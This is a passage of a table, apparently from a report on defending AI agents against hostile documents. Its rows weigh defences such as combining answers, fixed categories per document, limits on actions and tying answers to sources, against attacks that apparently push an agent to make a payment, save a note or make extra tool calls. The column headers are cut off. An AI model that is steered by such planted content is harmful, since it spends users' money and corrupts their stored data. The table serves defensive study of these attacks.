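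| Combining separate answers | Argued: helps if most useful documents are honest | Argued: helps if most useful documents are honest | Argued: helps if most useful documents are honest | Argued: no help |
| Fixed categories for each document | Argued: helps | Argued: limits the effect of each review | Argued: helps | Unknown |
| Limits on actions | Argued: no help with the link, but can stop an agent's payment | Argued: no help with the answer, but can stop a saved note | Argued: no help | Argued: can stop extra tool calls, but not needless reasoning |
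| Tying the answer to instructions or sources | Argued: helps | Argued: helps in part | Unknown | Argued: no help |
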